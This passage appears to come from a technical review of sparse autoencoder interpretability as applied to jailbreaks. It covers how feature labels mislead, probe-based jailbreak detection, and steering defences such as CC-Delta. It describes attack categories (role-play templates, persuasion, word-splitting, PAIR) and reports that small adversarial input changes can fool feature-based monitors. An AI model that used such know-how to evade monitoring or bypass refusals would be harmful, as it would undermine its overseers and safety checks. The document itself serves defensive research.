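Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* and named it the interpretability illusion. BERT is an early language model that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They gave it about 625,000 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and online novels.

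The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the sentences that activated it most began with a date and described an event. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase or a pocket. Anyone who searched only one collection would have had a clear label that seemed well supported.

To see how common this was, the team had two people read each set of ten sentences and note any pattern. The readers didn't know whether the sentences were the strongest for some direction or were chosen at random.

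| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both readers found a pattern | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The readers found patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction as often as they did for neurons, even though there is no reason to expect a random direction to mean anything. Each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average across the four collections.

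Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors, so if one sentence lies far along a direction, its neighbours probably do too. The top ten sentences can then share a theme even when the direction has none. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so searching a different collection finds a different group of neighbours. The readers also contributed to the patterns, since some found about three times as many per direction as others.

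Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. The team checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested in any single collection, but of only 1.9% across all four. Chance alone would produce almost no pairs that hold in all four, so these patterns are real, but they are much rarer than a search of one collection suggests.

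The directions SAEs find should be more meaningful than neurons or random vectors, but their labels usually come from the same procedure. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly defends that procedure on the grounds that each of its sets of strongest examples came from at least two kinds of text, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. For a jailbreak feature, a varied search would include ordinary fiction, harmless role-play and plain harmful requests as well as jailbreaks.

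### Precision and sensitivity

A label can be wrong because the feature fires without the theme, or because the theme appears and the feature doesn't fire. Two measures keep these errors apart:

precision = p(theme is present | feature fires)

sensitivity = p(feature fires | theme is present)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts contain a story, and a feature labelled "fiction" fires on 50 prompts, 40 of which contain a story. Its precision is 40/50, or 80%, and its sensitivity is 40/100, or 40%. The ten prompts that activate the feature most strongly might all contain stories, but reading them would not reveal the 60 story prompts that the feature missed.

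*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured both errors for labels that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Each label already had a score for how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. The team sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

For each label, Huang and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5, list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them in sentences. The neurons fired on 64% of these (their sensitivity). The team then searched a large body of text for places where each neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged that only 50% of the words there fitted the label (the precision). The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall. A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on a mention of Wednesday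 but not on one of Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The original score could miss such errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, the five strongest and five random ones. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The score can expose the mistake only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the random passages. If a fraction n of all passages contains it, the chance of that is

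1 − (1 − n)^5 ≈ 5n

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. The label would almost certainly get a perfect score, although half the years it names don't activate the neuron. A test that deliberately includes both years would reveal the error. Similarly, a test of a "role-play" label has to include many kinds of role-play, because a random sample of text will contain few of them.

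A theme could also be spread over several neurons. The team trained probes on groups of neurons with similar labels and scored them by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and has a maximum of 1. The score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. But 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of that performance didn't depend on choosing neurons by their labels.

### Features that miss their own theme

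These results concern neurons, and SAE features do considerably better. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, also found a way to measure sensitivity without writing a label first:

1. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature, including the ten strongest. Each passage had ten tokens on either side of the one where the feature fired.
2. They gave the passages to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and asked it to write ten new ones like them.
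3. They ran the new passages through the original model and its SAE.
4. They took the share of new passages on which the feature fired as its sensitivity.

Leaving out the label removes one source of confusion, because when a feature fails to fire on a passage written to match its label, the problem could be with either the feature or the label. When the team included automatic labels in early trials, the new passages activated the features less often, apparently because the labels were too general.

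They applied the method to SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. So most of the features they tested fire reliably on text like their own examples. But in one of the large SAEs, 82 of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A feature's examples can therefore share a clear theme without the feature reliably detecting that theme.

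Low sensitivity came mostly from the features themselves, not from poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini. Human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They rated 79% of the passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of real examples mixed in as a control, and rated only one passage unrelated.

The averages probably overstate how useful SAEs are for studying jailbreak strategies. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to supply 15 passages in two million tokens, and features that often stopped firing when the passages were shortened. This removed 51% of features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest. Jailbreaks are rare in ordinary text, and a strategy concept would have to relate parts of a long prompt to each other, so a feature for a strategy could easily be excluded on both grounds.

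The method also measures each feature against its own examples, however narrow they are. A feature that fires only on screenplays could score 1.0, but if its label is "fiction", the label's sensitivity is low because the feature doesn't fire on novels. Training can make this worse through feature absorption, cited by Tian and colleagues, in which a general feature, such as one for mathematics, stops firing when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, is active. A "fiction" feature could likewise stop firing on screenplays when a screenplay feature is active.

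This may be one reason why larger SAEs have lower sensitivity. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a related problem in vision models. They matched features to human-annotated concepts, then changed one attribute of an image at a time and checked whether the matching feature responded selectively and in the expected direction. Larger SAEs could do worse on this test. Farzam and colleagues' prompts, which pair each goal with different framings, would allow an equivalent test for jailbreaks.

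### What a firing means when jailbreaks are rare

As with Aswal and Hudelot's filter, a feature's label can look accurate on a balanced test set and still be wrong most of the time in use. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of jailbreaks and 5% of ordinary prompts, and jailbreaks make up 1% of traffic. Out of 10,000 prompts, it fires on 90 of the 100 jailbreaks and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary prompts, so only about 15% of its firings (90 of 585) are on jailbreaks.

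In general, if s is the sensitivity, f is the share of ordinary prompts on which the feature fires, and π is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, then

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

| Share of prompts that are jailbreaks | Share of firings that are on jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% |

The feature is the same in every row. A researcher who tests it on equal numbers of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts will find that 95% of the prompts it fires on are jailbreaks, and may label it "jailbreak". If jailbreaks make up 1% of traffic, it would have to fire on no more than about 0.9% of ordinary prompts for even half of the prompts it fires on to be jailbreaks.

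Most of the 495 ordinary prompts could be harmless stories, in which case the label should be "fiction". The feature's strongest examples might not show this if the jailbreaks contain the most elaborate stories. The feature could still be useful for screening, because a prompt on which it fires is 15 times as likely to be a jailbreak as a random prompt.

### Labels that describe wording

Even when a feature does respond to a theme, its label may describe a phrase. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, call this frequency bias. They model a text as having a topic **c**₀ that drifts slightly with each word:

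**c**_n = **c**_{n−1} + **ε**_n

All the words in a text share its starting topic, while each small step **ε**_n reflects local patterns of language. A text of N words therefore has one topic but N local patterns, and the prompts in the data averaged 178 tokens. An SAE learns to reconstruct each token separately, and nothing in its training separates the topic from the local pattern. When researchers look for the passages that activate a feature most strongly, they mostly see common phrases rather than the topic.

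The argument is less rigorous than the equation suggests, because the topic influences every word in this model and so isn't rare from one token to the next. The examples are more convincing, although the authors chose them. The passages that activated one feature most strongly nearly all contained instructions to bring something to the boil and reduce the heat, and those for another repeated phrases such as "when I was a child". The resulting labels were about cooking instructions and childhood, but both features might respond to little more than these phrases.

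Wu and colleagues' remedy is to build labels from a fixed vocabulary instead of passages. As with the logit lens, they look for words that resemble the feature's direction, but they skip words that also resemble many other features. This gives more varied words, but it may also make it easier to invent a theme that connects them. The words for one feature included "mirror", "household", "echo", "click" and "Roman", and its label was "interior design and household elements". The procedure also doesn't use the text that activates the feature, so the labels need separate tests of precision and sensitivity before they can be used to describe what a feature responds to.

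Jailbreaks are especially prone to this problem because attackers copy one another's templates. If many role-play jailbreaks open with the same phrase, a feature that responds only to that phrase would still have role-play jailbreaks as its strongest examples. One of Aswal and Hudelot's features similarly responded to the phrase that began all their prompts. To check whether a feature responds to the phrase or the strategy, a researcher would need role-play prompts that avoid the phrase and harmless prompts that contain it.

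### Small changes to the input

Attackers also change their wording to get past defences, so a feature that detects a concept in ordinary text may miss it in an attack. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the input could change which concepts an SAE appeared to show in most of the situations they tested, with little effect on the language model's own activations. A monitor that watches named features could therefore miss an altered prompt that the model processes much as before. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE features may be unsuitable for monitoring unless researchers first make them more stable.

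For example, the story feature in the toy SAE from earlier fires only when the first entry of the activation is above 0.5, so it fires weakly at 0.55 and not at all at 0.45. A monitor that records only whether the feature fires would report that the story had disappeared, even though the activation had barely changed.

SAEs can still be useful against jailbreaks despite this kind of instability. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) found that replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction made several kinds of attack less successful. This method doesn't require labeling the features.

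### Readable features in models that have learned nothing

If a feature's label reveals something a model has learned, features from an untrained model should be harder to label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with their parameters replaced by random numbers.

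A language model wrote a label for each of 100 features per SAE. It then used the label to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages were the ones on which the feature fires. In many settings, labels for the models with random weights did about as well as labels for the trained models, and in the largest model the results overlapped.

A control helps explain why. In the random models, each word still enters the network as the same vector every time, so a feature can pick out that word, and a label such as "fires on the word *store*" is easy to write and check. In the control, the team gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so the network could not recognise words, and the labels did little better than guessing.

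The features of trained models did differ in how many words they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on word i. (With base 2, the result is in bits.) A feature that fires only on "screenplay" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if features there respond to more abstract themes. In the random models, it stayed low.

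Heap and colleagues argue that good average label scores don't prove that SAEs find what models have learned, but they don't claim that SAEs fail to do so. They also mention results more favourable to SAEs. An earlier study of one-layer models found that label scores clearly distinguished trained models from random ones, and another study found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. The random Pythia models also scored relatively poorly at the smallest size.

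For jailbreaks, the finding matters most when a feature responds to single words in an early layer. A feature that fires on "screenplay" and "storyline" might appear even in an untrained model, so its label is weak evidence that the model has learned a concept of fiction. A later-layer feature that fires on stories with few words in common would be better evidence, because such features seldom appear in untrained models.

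Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, later randomized parts of the SAE rather than the model. They froze the features' directions at random values in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, they let the directions change but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. On an automated test of interpretability, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90.

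This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears, because each version could still learn a lot. With random directions, the encoder still learns when each feature should fire, which is what a label usually describes. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. As with the random models, the result mainly shows that the usual scores can't establish that an SAE has found the model's real features.

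In a second, more direct test, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare, and trained four types of SAE to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. If SAEs for language models behave similarly, they could lack a feature for an unusual jailbreak strategy even if the model has a concept of it. Failing to find the feature would then be only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

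### Detection without labels

A developer who only wants to stop jailbreaks may not need feature labels. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Anthropic built to protect its Claude models from attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the model's activations at every layer as the model writes. Anthropic trained the probe on whole conversations marked as harmful or harmless, without having to name what the probe's direction represents.

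Because the marks apply to whole conversations, the probe has to work out which words matter. Training averages its scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token can't trigger it, and then weights the error at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_t′)

where z_t is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions. If the scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 3, the weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. The probe can therefore treat the harmless start of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation costs it a lot.

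The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose attempts weren't in the training data. They set its threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a separate classifier built from a small Claude model, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

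In the full system, the probe selects exchanges for a second classifier to check. The team ran it on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, close to the 5.85% of prompts on which the feature in the base-rate example fires. The two scores together would have led to a refusal in 0.05% of traffic, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on. A signal that is usually wrong when it fires can therefore still be useful if something more accurate checks it.

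The system also held up well against people trying to break it. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and none that worked on all eight. This is much stronger evidence of practical value than Cunningham and colleagues would have had from a feature with a convincing label.

The probe learned to detect a harm topic, so an analyst can't use its score to tell which disguise an attacker used. To identify the disguise, the analyst would need features whose labels had passed tests of precision and sensitivity on prompts that vary the disguise and the topic separately.

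## Whether changing a feature changes the model's behaviour

A feature can have an accurate label and still have no influence on the answer. Suppose a researcher gives a model 500 harmful requests plainly, then gives it the same 500 requests inside stories. A feature labelled "fiction" fires on every story and on none of the plain requests. The model refuses 95% of the plain requests and 30% of the stories, so

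p(refusal | feature active) = 30%

p(refusal | feature inactive) = 95%

Now suppose that no later part of the model reads this feature, and that the stories succeed because they also weaken a separate signal of harm. If the researcher switches the feature off in the stories, the model still refuses 30% of them. If the researcher switches it on in the plain requests, the model still refuses 95%. Over all 1,000 prompts, the refusal rate is therefore the same whichever way the researcher sets the feature:

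p(refusal | do(feature active)) = p(refusal | do(feature inactive)) = 62.5%

The feature correlates perfectly with the strategy but has no effect on the model's behaviour. Collecting more prompts of the same two kinds wouldn't show this, because the feature and the signal of harm always change together in those prompts.

### A feature that predicts answers without controlling them

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, found a real case of this kind while studying how models reason about social customs. They gave models a situation, a country and a false statement about that country's customs, for example, that Indonesians open gifts immediately. A model resists the false statement if its advice follows the real custom.

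In one model, Qwen 3.5 27B, a single SAE feature predicted resistance with an AUROC of at least 0.83, compared with about 0.91 for a probe on the full activation. The feature was active for 89% of the answers that resisted and 37% of those that didn't. Qwen resisted about 44% of the time overall, so these figures imply that it resisted about 65% of the time when the feature was active and 12% when it wasn't.

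The team then changed the feature while Qwen wrote 200 answers. Qwen resisted 46.2% of the time without any change, 46.2% when the feature was switched off and 49.5% when it was switched on. Tripling the feature's strength had no further effect. The difference was about 3 percentage points in the experiment, compared with 53 in the observations.

The intervention changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so the small effect doesn't mean that it failed to reach the output. Resistance also had room to rise, since it went from 47.0% to 76.5% when Arif and colleagues erased the false statement from Qwen's activations before the middle layers. They think that many directions carry the response by this depth and that the feature only reflects it. With 200 answers, they can't exclude a modest effect, because the interval for switching the feature on ran from 0 to 7 points above a random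 feature.

A label based on the experiment's purpose would also have been wrong. The feature often fired when Qwen departed from a true statement about a custom, so it tracks departures from the prompt's claims, whether those claims are true or false.

### Three ways to change an activation

Ablation, steering and patching all change an activation **h** along a direction **v**. The formulas below assume **v** has length 1. The last column applies them to the ship's-cook scene from the toy example, where **h** = (3, 2) and the story direction is **v** = (1, 0).

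| Intervention | New activation | Ship's-cook scene |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | **h** − (**h** · **v**) **v** | (0, 2) |
| Steering | **h** + α**v** | (−2, 2) if α = −5 |
| Patching | **h** + ((**h**_ref − **h**) · **v**) **v** | (0.2, 2) with the plain egg question as reference |

Ablation tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the component along **v** by setting that component to zero. But zero isn't always a neutral value. The plain question has a value of 0.2 along the story direction, and in a real model every ordinary prompt may be far from zero.

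Steering tests whether the answer is sensitive to **v**. The researcher chooses α, so a large enough value may produce an effect that **v** never has in ordinary use.

Patching uses **h**_ref, a value that the model computed on another prompt. It can therefore test whether the natural difference between a jailbreak and a plain request affects the model's behaviour, which is why LOCA uses it. The result depends on the reference prompt, and a reference that also differs in topic would mix the effects of topic and strategy.

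SAE features need some extra care, because a feature's strength comes from the encoder and can differ from **h** · **v**. In the toy SAE, a line of code has the activation (−2, −2) and the story feature is off. Ablating the story direction nevertheless changes the activation to (0, −2), because the code feature's direction overlaps with it. Arif and colleagues avoided this by using

**h** + (z* − z) **d**

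where z is the feature's current strength, z* is the new one and **d** is the feature's direction in the decoder. If the feature is already off, switching it off changes nothing.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature is necessary for a jailbreak if removing it makes the model refuse. It is sufficient if adding it to the plain request makes the model comply. A feature can be one without being the other. If a story gives the model two separate reasons to comply, each represented by its own feature, either feature may be sufficient and neither is necessary. If the model complies only when a request seems both fictional and harmless, the features for fiction and harmlessness are both necessary, but neither is sufficient.

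Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measure both properties as fractions of a natural difference. They take two matched prompts, one that produces a behaviour and one that doesn't. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of the behaviour on the two prompts. Installing the first prompt's feature value in the second gives a new rate p₀′, and removing it from the first, by copying in the second prompt's value, gives p₁′. Then

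installation = (p₀′ − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀)

removal = (p₁ − p₁′) / (p₁ − p₀)

Installing the feature measures how far it is enough to produce the behaviour, and removing it measures how much the behaviour depends on it. Suppose a model answers 80% of story jailbreaks and 5% of the plain requests. If removing the fiction feature lowers the 80% to 50%, the removal score is the 30-point drop divided by the original 75-point gap, or 0.4.

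Another test of dependence is called rescue. The experimenter first makes a change that alters both the feature and the behaviour, then restores only the feature. The score is the share of the behavioural change that this reverses.

Their main experiments compared questions about known and unknown names to study whether a model declines to answer because it lacks information about the person, film, city or song. They also tested 147 features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects in a small model, Pythia 70M, as a case where the features should affect the model's behaviour.

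| What they changed | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 grammar features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Single feature for unknown names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Single feature for known names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |

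In Llama, copying the direction's value from questions about unknown names into questions about known names reproduced nearly all the difference in behaviour, but removing it from questions about unknown names hardly changed the behaviour. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. A researcher who ran only one of the tests would have reached opposite conclusions about the two models.

For both single features, the intervals for installing and removing the feature include zero. Another team had published these features as signals of whether the model recognises a name, based partly on steering experiments.

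Results also depend on how the experimenter writes a value into the model. Che and Li wrote the same grammar values with a second method, which matched the requested feature strengths more closely, but installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. Later layers take the residual stream as input, not the SAE's feature strengths, so an edit can match those strengths more closely and still work less well in the model.

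### Choosing features by what a jailbreak changes

Assogba and colleagues turned their comparison of requests with and without a template into a jailbreak defence called CC-Delta. It selects features in five steps:

1. It runs the plain request and the jailbreak, and records the SAE features on the words they share.
2. It averages each feature's strength over those words and subtracts the jailbreak's average from the plain request's.
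3. It discards features whose difference is nonzero in more than 95% of pairs, because these probably reflect the templates' style.
4. It tests whether the median difference for each remaining feature is above or below zero.
5. It ranks the features that pass by the size of the median difference relative to its standard deviation.

Step 4 uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to be positive or negative. It ignores zeros and doesn't assume a normal distribution. With 65,000 features, a 5% threshold could let through more than 3,000 by chance. The team therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits false positives to an expected 5% of the features that pass.

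To defend a model, CC-Delta shifts the top features by their average difference, multiplied by a chosen strength. If a jailbreak usually weakens a feature, the method strengthens it again.

The team selected features using 2,020 pairs, made from 404 harmful requests and five templates. Four of the templates set up a persona or special mode, and the fifth is a request for an encyclopedia article. They tested the defence on 404 other requests with 12 attacks, including a held-out template, five kinds of persuasion and an attack that splits up sensitive words. The thirteenth attack, PAIR, uses another language model to revise a prompt for up to 20 turns based on the target's answers.

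For comparison, they also tried dense steering, which steers the same layer without an SAE, using the average difference between the activations for plain requests and jailbreaks. The safety score has a maximum of 100 and falls as answers become more harmful. Utility is the average of scores for general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. For each method, the table gives the safest setting that lowered none of these three scores by more than 10 points.

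| Model | Safety without steering | With CC-Delta | With dense steering | Utility without steering | With CC-Delta | With dense steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 84.4 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 | 80.3 | 84.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 84.7 | 79.5 | 80.8 |

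CC-Delta's advantage over dense steering is clear in Qwen and Llama but small in the Gemma models, at 0.4 points in the larger one. The comparison may also slightly favour CC-Delta, because both its number of features and its strength can be tuned, while dense steering has only a strength. In Llama, dense steering went abruptly from having little effect to doing serious damage, so it may have had no useful setting.

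On attacks absent from the training data, CC-Delta did better than dense steering in all four models. On attacks in the training data, dense steering did better in Gemma 2 9B. The PAIR attack was much harder to stop. With losses again limited to 10 points, safety scores reached only 25 to 36 with CC-Delta and 18 to 24 with dense steering. Allowing losses of up to 25 points raised CC-Delta's score to 63 to 68 in three models, but only to 34 in Gemma 2 9B, while dense steering scored 18 to 48.

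Assogba and colleagues selected features in Llama by matching words and applying a statistical test. When they left out either step, the model lost more utility for the same level of safety. Effective protection often required changing tens to hundreds of features.

### What the successful features mean

Assogba and colleagues examined the 25 highest-ranked features in Llama. All 25 were weaker under the jailbreaks, and only six were active at all. They suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates, with less need to introduce new ones.

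The selection procedure may exaggerate this pattern. It measures features only on the words of the original request, so it misses those that activate only on the template. It also discards any feature that all five templates reliably strengthen on the request's words, which is how a general "disguised request" feature might behave. A persona feature could pass this filter, because only four of the five templates set up a persona or special mode. None appears in the top 25, which is some evidence that persona features do not consistently spread to the request's words at this layer.

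The labels don't explain much either. The top feature responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, which could plausibly matter to refusal. The second has no clear pattern. The third responds to musicians, though many of the passages that activate it mention danger or harm. Others respond to healthy drinks and Java code. The team deliberately ignored labels when selecting features, and they conclude that explaining behaviour through individual features "remains quite challenging".

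Even with better labels, successful steering wouldn't confirm them, because CC-Delta adds the same vector to every activation it changes. Let **Δ** be the vector of average differences, with zeros for the features not selected. CC-Delta encodes **h** as **z**, adds α**Δ**, decodes the result, and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error **e**:

**h**_new = W_dec(**z** + α**Δ**) + b_dec + **e**

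where **e** = **h** − W_dec **z** − b_dec

The terms in **z** and b_dec cancel, leaving

**h**_new = **h** + αW_dec **Δ**

The last term doesn't depend on the prompt. Assogba and colleagues confirmed that adding this one vector gives practically identical activations, and it avoids running the SAE on every token.

Many different sets of features can add up to the same vector. In the toy SAE, the directions for stories, cooking and code are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Subtracting one unit of the story feature adds (−1, 0) to the activation. Adding one unit each of cooking and code also adds (−1, 0). The model receives the same change in both cases, so no result could show that "less fiction" is the right description rather than "more cooking and code".

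The SAE still helped the team find a good vector. When they used the same word matching with dense steering, increasing the steering strength no longer improved safety. To learn what an individual feature contributes, they would have to change that feature alone and predict from its label which prompts the change should affect.

### Whether a simpler method would do

AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025 by Wu, Arora and colleagues, is less favourable to SAEs. Its subtitle ends "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders", and Che and Li cite it as evidence that SAE steering may do worse than simple prompting. Assogba and colleagues respond that earlier studies of this kind steered only a few features and may have relied too much on automatic labels.

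Their own results are mixed. A short reminder to behave responsibly, placed before the prompt, raised Llama's safety score to 77.3 with no loss of utility, while CC-Delta reached only 74.1 under the 10-point limit. In the other three models, the reminder scored between 60.1 and 64.1, below CC-Delta each time, with almost no loss of utility.

These comparisons should matter to a developer choosing a defence, but they are weak evidence about whether a model has strategy concepts. A reminder can work without anyone identifying a feature. A model could also rely on a feature that works poorly for steering, because other features have the same effect or because changing it damages something else.

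### Harm features upstream of refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that influence refusal through other features. In each layer, they started with the ten features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, then estimated each feature's effect on the first word of the answer. They kept the features with the largest estimated effects and confirmed that changing these features could change whether the models refused.

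They repeated the search for seven kinds of harm and classified the features that appeared for all seven as refusal features, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. They classified the rest as harm features. The team did not rely on automatic labels, which it thought might be unfaithful.

If the harm features are upstream, weakening them should also weaken the refusal features. The team compared this effect with the effect of weakening random sets of features 100 times as large.

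| Model | Drop in refusal features after changing harm features | After changing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 19% |

This is causal evidence for a path from harm features to refusal features. However, all the candidate features already resembled the refusal direction. A change to one of them can persist in the residual stream and directly alter the activation the SAE computes for another, even if the model doesn't use its recognition of harm to decide to refuse. The random features don't control for this, because they needn't resemble the refusal direction. A better control would be features that resemble it just as closely but have no connection to harm. The experiment also pushed the harm features outside their natural range.

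Yeo and colleagues then examined jailbreaks that rewrite harmful requests to seem harmless. They had GPT-4o turn each jailbreak back into an explicit request, and kept the cases in which the model refused the explicit version. In successful jailbreaks, the refusal features were 73% weaker than in the explicit versions for Gemma and 40% weaker for Llama. In failed jailbreaks, they were 18% weaker for Gemma and 10% weaker for Llama. Harm features were also 49% weaker in Gemma's successful jailbreaks, but only 10% weaker in Llama's.

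This second comparison is observational, since the prompts differ in more than these features. It fits the idea that some jailbreaks weaken refusal while leaving the representation of harm mostly intact, at least in Llama. It doesn't identify a strategy concept, because the upstream features concern subjects such as violence and drugs. Researchers could search for strategy concepts with the same approach, by looking for features that recur across topics but only under one framing, then testing whether those features affect the refusal features.

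### Excessive strength and arbitrary vectors

Strong steering can make an unused feature look important. Che and Li tested the published feature for unknown names. When they first repeated the original steering on 400 questions, Gemma declined to answer 79% of them, up from 33%. They then set the feature to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile of its usual strengths, at the last token of the name. The rate rose by only 1.5 percentage points, with an interval that included zero. At the same token, a value beyond any that occurred naturally raised it by 12.0 points.

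Experimenters can avoid making too large a change by recording the feature's strengths on ordinary prompts and staying within that range. A positive control helps show that changes this modest can affect the model's behaviour. Che and Li used a refusal direction as their control. Setting it to its average value for refused prompts raised refusals by 29 points.

Very strong steering can also stop jailbreaks by making the model unable to write coherently. At the safest setting that Assogba and colleagues tried on Gemma 2 9B, CC-Delta's safety score was 98.9 and its fluency score was zero. Counting refusals separately from incoherent answers would keep experimenters from mistaking incoherence for better recognition of harm.

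Changing a feature at ordinary strength can have an effect just because almost any change would, as Ball and colleagues found with random vectors. If weakening a fiction feature stops 40 of 100 jailbreaks and a random change of the same size stops 30, only the extra 10 are evidence about the fiction feature. The random change should act on the same tokens in the same layer. Several random directions are better than one, because a single direction may happen to affect refusal.

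### Backup features and features with several functions

A feature can also matter even when removing it has little effect. Suppose either of two features is enough for a story jailbreak to succeed. Removing one might leave the success rate at 80%, while removing both lowers it to 20%. An experimenter who tested them separately would conclude that neither mattered. Later components of a network can also compensate for a removed one. Che and Li cite studies in which this happened after researchers removed attention layers or heads, and they suspect that it explains the very small removal effect in Llama.

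Removing one feature may do nothing if others can back it up. Removing related features together helps, as long as random groups of the same size serve as a control. Rescue also helps, because restoring just one of the backups can bring the behaviour back. But rescue can fail when several features have to work together, so Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue scores. The number of tokens also matters, since in their refusal experiment removing the direction at one token had a much smaller effect than removing it more broadly.

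Polysemantic features cause the opposite problem, because changing one may affect the answer through a function its label doesn't mention. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing features important for reasoning also severely impaired a model's ability to produce formal output. A conclusion about reasoning based only on the wrong answers would miss this second effect.

A role-play jailbreak works only if the model follows the instruction to play the role, so weakening a "role-play" feature might restore refusal just by making the model worse at following any instruction. CC-Delta's results suggest this is a real possibility, because instruction following fell roughly in line with gains in safety. Testing the same change on harmless role-play and on unrelated instructions would show how specific it is. If the model also stops writing numbered lists when asked, the "role-play"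 label is too narrow.

### Patching through a dormant path

Patching avoids arbitrary strengths by inserting a value taken from a real prompt, but it can still create an activation that no prompt would produce. Patching along a direction can change the output by activating a dormant path, one that the model doesn't use for the behaviour in question. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call the resulting error an interpretability illusion.

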